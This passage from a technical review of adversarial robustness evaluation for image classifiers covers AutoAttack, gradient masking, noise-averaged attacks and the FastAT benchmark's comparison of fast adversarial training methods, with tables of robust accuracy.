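| APGD on a ratio of logits | The same, towards nine wrong classes in turn | Less than 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | 70 points |

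APGD (automatic PGD) starts with steps of 2ε to explore the ball and checks its progress at set intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it goes back to the best point so far and refines it with the smaller steps.

The ratio of logits deals with overconfident networks. For a correctly classified image whose three highest logits are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the loss is

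−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, this is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if the network multiplies all its logits by 1,000. At that scale, rounding makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero.

Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradient entries were zero in a published network whose accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack. Dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD much more effective. The ratio attack cut accuracy to 41.16% without this rescaling. Another network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the ratio attack.

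Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 networks. The difference was between 0.1 and 6.8 points for the six networks that were robust to perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test. Three of its attacks follow gradients, so when the loss is rough enough, the result depends on the remaining one, Square Attack, which makes 5,000 random queries. In their test of a network with k-winners-take-all, a discontinuous activation function, FAB found no adversarial examples, APGD on cross-entropy left 39.99% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. A longer random search might well have reduced accuracy further.

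Agreement among the four attacks suggests that a network isn't masking its gradients. On the networks that Pan trained with the reset, FAB and Square Attack lowered accuracy by at most another 0.02 points after the two APGD attacks.

Pan also compared which images survive AutoAttack on different networks, using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical. The average over pairs of 16 healthy networks was 0.82, and a collapsed network scored 0.386. This could become a useful test, but the evidence includes only one collapsed network. Ordering the images by how hard they are to classify without an attack gives 0.79, so most of the agreement among healthy networks has little to do with robustness.

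### Attacks that average the loss over noise

If roughness in the loss misleads the gradient, an attacker can smooth the loss first. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, replace the gradient in each PGD step with an average over m noisy copies of the current image:

(1/m) · [ ∇ℓ(x + δ + η₁) + … + ∇ℓ(x + δ + η_m) ]

As the number of noisy copies m grows, their average gradient approaches the gradient of the loss averaged over the noise η. Because η is Gaussian, this averaged loss is a smoothed version of the original called its Weierstrass transform. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to explain why a random start helps in training, but RS-FGSM draws only one noisy copy.

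The one-pixel loss from earlier, L(δ) = 1.2 + δ − 0.3 · sin(10δ), shows what the averaging does. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves the overall slope of 1 unchanged and multiplies the ripple by e^(−50σ²). The smoothed slope is

1 − 3e^(−50σ²) · cos(10δ)

At δ = 0 the slope is −1.65 for σ = 0.05, which still has the wrong sign, so with too little noise the attack still steps in the wrong direction. For σ = 0.2 the slope there is 0.59, and it is positive everywhere once σ exceeds 0.148. In a real network, too much noise makes the copies so different from the image that their gradients carry little information about it. Eustratiadis and colleagues chose σ = 0.05 for normalised images and 16 copies per step.

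The six defences tested have rough loss surfaces. Four add random noise inside the network, and the other two, k-winners-take-all and an anti-adversary layer, are deterministic. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for both deterministic defences and two of the noisy ones.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | With averaging | PGD, 100 steps | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
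| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

Averaging takes many gradients per step, so the fair comparison is between attacks that use similar numbers of gradients. On a deterministic network, ten averaged steps take 160 gradients and 100 plain steps take 100. In this comparison, averaging was clearly more effective against k-winners-take-all (33.1%, versus 48.2% with plain steps) but made almost no difference against the anti-adversary layer (43.9% versus 43.6%).

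Attacks on networks that use randomness at test time need another kind of averaging. Athalye and colleagues compute the gradient repeatedly at the same point and average over the network's randomness. This has no effect on a deterministic network, which returns the same gradient every time, and it doesn't smooth the loss between neighbouring points. Against parametric noise injection, accuracy was 50.6% with neither kind of averaging, 49.1% and 48.7% with one kind, and 34.8% with both. Using both takes 16 times as many gradients as using one, but doubling the number of samples for either kind alone did not bring accuracy down to 34.8%.

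Smoothing also strengthened an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, lowering accuracy on k-winners-take-all from 70.2% to 64.5%. A rough loss surface can therefore also hinder attacks that don't use true gradients.

Eustratiadis and colleagues did not compare their attack with AutoAttack, and none of their six defences is one of the single-step remedies. Their attack would be a natural test for a network that scores well under PGD after single-step training, especially because the random step of Tramèr and colleagues exposed masking with a single noisy copy of the input.

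### Warnings during training

Running AutoAttack after every epoch would take longer than most fast training runs. Teymourian and colleagues instead monitor PertAlign, their name for the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, which is almost free to compute. For a short step of length α in direction v,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient g. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns. If the gradient only shrinks along the step, the cosine stays at 1 until the slope reverses, although the linear forecast is already too high.

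A normal reading does not rule out masking. Pan used a related measure, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack, which was 0.854 in the collapsed network that scored 7.6% under AutoAttack. Two attacks can agree because they follow the same misleading gradient.

### The FastAT Benchmark

The scores in earlier sections are hard to compare because they come from different networks, schedules and attacks. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* had already reported in 2023 that methods in this field used inconsistent training settings. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs without extra data. They used one 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a slightly different one for Tiny-ImageNet. They ran each method with three random seeds.

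The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over the three runs. LIET is a single-step method designed to remove information about the label during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 | 1,996 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 1,902 |
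| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 21.21% ± 2.37 | 18.81% ± 0.21 | 2,943 |
| GAT | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 22.06% ± 0.08 | 11.33% ± 0.06 | 2,876 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
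| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 7,027 |

Stronger noise helped on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM came within three points of the best PGD result and took 28% as long, with no penalty term. GradAlign did no better than N-FGSM on average and took almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign was less robust than PGD with weight averaging and took longer (35,944 seconds against 28,573).

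Some methods outside the table also did well. A variant of RS-FGSM that aims for smoother convergence trained on CIFAR-10 in 1,824 seconds, the fastest of all 21 methods, and scored 48.64%. The prior-guided method scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10 and stayed close to LIET on the other datasets. However, it needed 18.57 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as N-FGSM.

Chao Pan and Xin Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Many easily do so against plain PGD, but none matched PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET's 0.11-point lead over it on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the variation between seeds. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so independent replication would be useful, though their code is public.

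### A masked run behind ELLE's average

ELLE's spread of 25 points on CIFAR-10 shows that its three runs ended very differently. Pan and Yao's tables give averages, not individual runs, but the mean and spread together put bounds on the lowest run. For three numbers with mean m and sample standard deviation s, the lowest is between m − 1.15s and m − 0.58s. It is farthest from the mean when the other two are equal, and closest when it ties with another.

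| Attack on the ELLE networks | Mean and standard deviation | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.74% ± 3.46 | 46.7% to 48.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 47.19% ± 8.82 | 37.0% to 42.1% |
| CR Attack | 39.77% ± 12.77 | 25.0% to 32.4% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 3.3% to 17.9% |

Every run scored at least 46% under ten-step PGD, but at least one scored below 18% under AutoAttack. CR Attack, a second strong attack in the benchmark, also missed much of the weakness.

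If AutoAttack was at least as strong as ten-step PGD on every run, the range for AutoAttack narrows further. A lowest score of 17.9% would require another run at 61.6%, but no ELLE run can have scored above 54.7% under PGD. Under that assumption, the weakest network scored between 3% and 5% and the other two averaged 46% to 47%, so the published mean of 32.46% is not representative of any of them.

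This inference rests on rounded summary statistics, and the individual results would confirm or refute it. Pan and Yao attribute the spread to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random seed. But an ordinary collapse also shows up under ten-step PGD, and this one did not. The benchmark's label smoothing changes the size of the loss, which ELLE's penalty depends on, so a penalty weight chosen for training without label smoothing may have been wrong here.

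On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 4 to 7 points higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack for 19 of the 21 methods. The gap was 18 points for ELLE and 14 for the method of Kim and colleagues. The latter's runs varied little, and the gap must have been at least 11 points in each. That method therefore seems to produce partial masking regularly under these settings, not just with an unlucky seed.

### More classes

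Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly stable across datasets, which is true for most methods, with the output-smoothing methods as the main exception. One of these, NuAT, scored highest among single-step methods on CIFAR-10 but lowest on CIFAR-100, below even plain FGSM.

NuAT seems to have failed for different reasons on the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, ten-step PGD overstated its robustness by 11 points, compared with 5 to 7 for every other method, so masking probably played a part. Its clean accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD overstated its robustness by a normal amount, but the network classified only 26.6% of clean images correctly. It had learned too little, as one would expect from too strong a penalty.

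GAT has the opposite problem. Its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 57.3%, nine points higher than PGD training with weight averaging, and the gap between its accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack was normal. Its penalty was probably too weak for 200 classes. Pan later fixed a NuAT-like method by changing the penalty weights, so these rows are better evidence about settings that don't transfer than about output smoothing itself.

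A regulariser for abnormal examples, which are those whose loss decreases under the attack, was also unreliable on the largest dataset, Tiny-ImageNet. Combined with N-FGSM, it averaged 8.74% there with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have ended near zero.

### Rescued and masked checkpoints

Plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, while other researchers measured almost zero at the same budget. The results differ because the benchmark averages the weights during training and tests the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Even if a run collapses, the tested network can be fairly robust because it was saved before the collapse or because its averaged weights still mostly reflect earlier training.

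A small standard deviation is therefore no evidence of stable training. FGSM's standard deviation is only 0.30 points, yet all three seeds collapsed when Pan retrained it under the same protocol. The RS-FGSM result is consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%, about where the rescued FGSM runs ended.

Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy can also do harm. In one of Pan's runs, this rule selected a masked network with 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the network's training attack and PGD was only 0.055. Multiplying each checkpoint's score by this cosine would have rejected that network, but not the one whose cosine was 0.854.

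Pan and Yao apply weight averaging and a label smoothing of 0.4 to all methods. Weight averaging clearly favors methods that collapse, because it rescues them and adds less to the others, though Pan and Yao argue that neither technique gives any method an advantage. Judging by the two PGD rows, weight averaging also adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, more than the difference between N-FGSM and LIET. Label smoothing can itself encourage masking, and the benchmark has no runs without it.

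Pan later tested the method with the reset under the same protocol. In the results, the choice of attack affects the ranking even among healthy networks. Under 50-step PGD, LIET leads on CIFAR-10 with 55.97%, ahead of Pan's method (54.63%) and PGD with weight averaging (54.17%). Under AutoAttack, the order of the three reverses.

All these comparisons use small networks and limit the change to each pixel to 8/255. N-FGSM was stable under these conditions, but it failed on PathMNIST and on a wider network with a larger limit.
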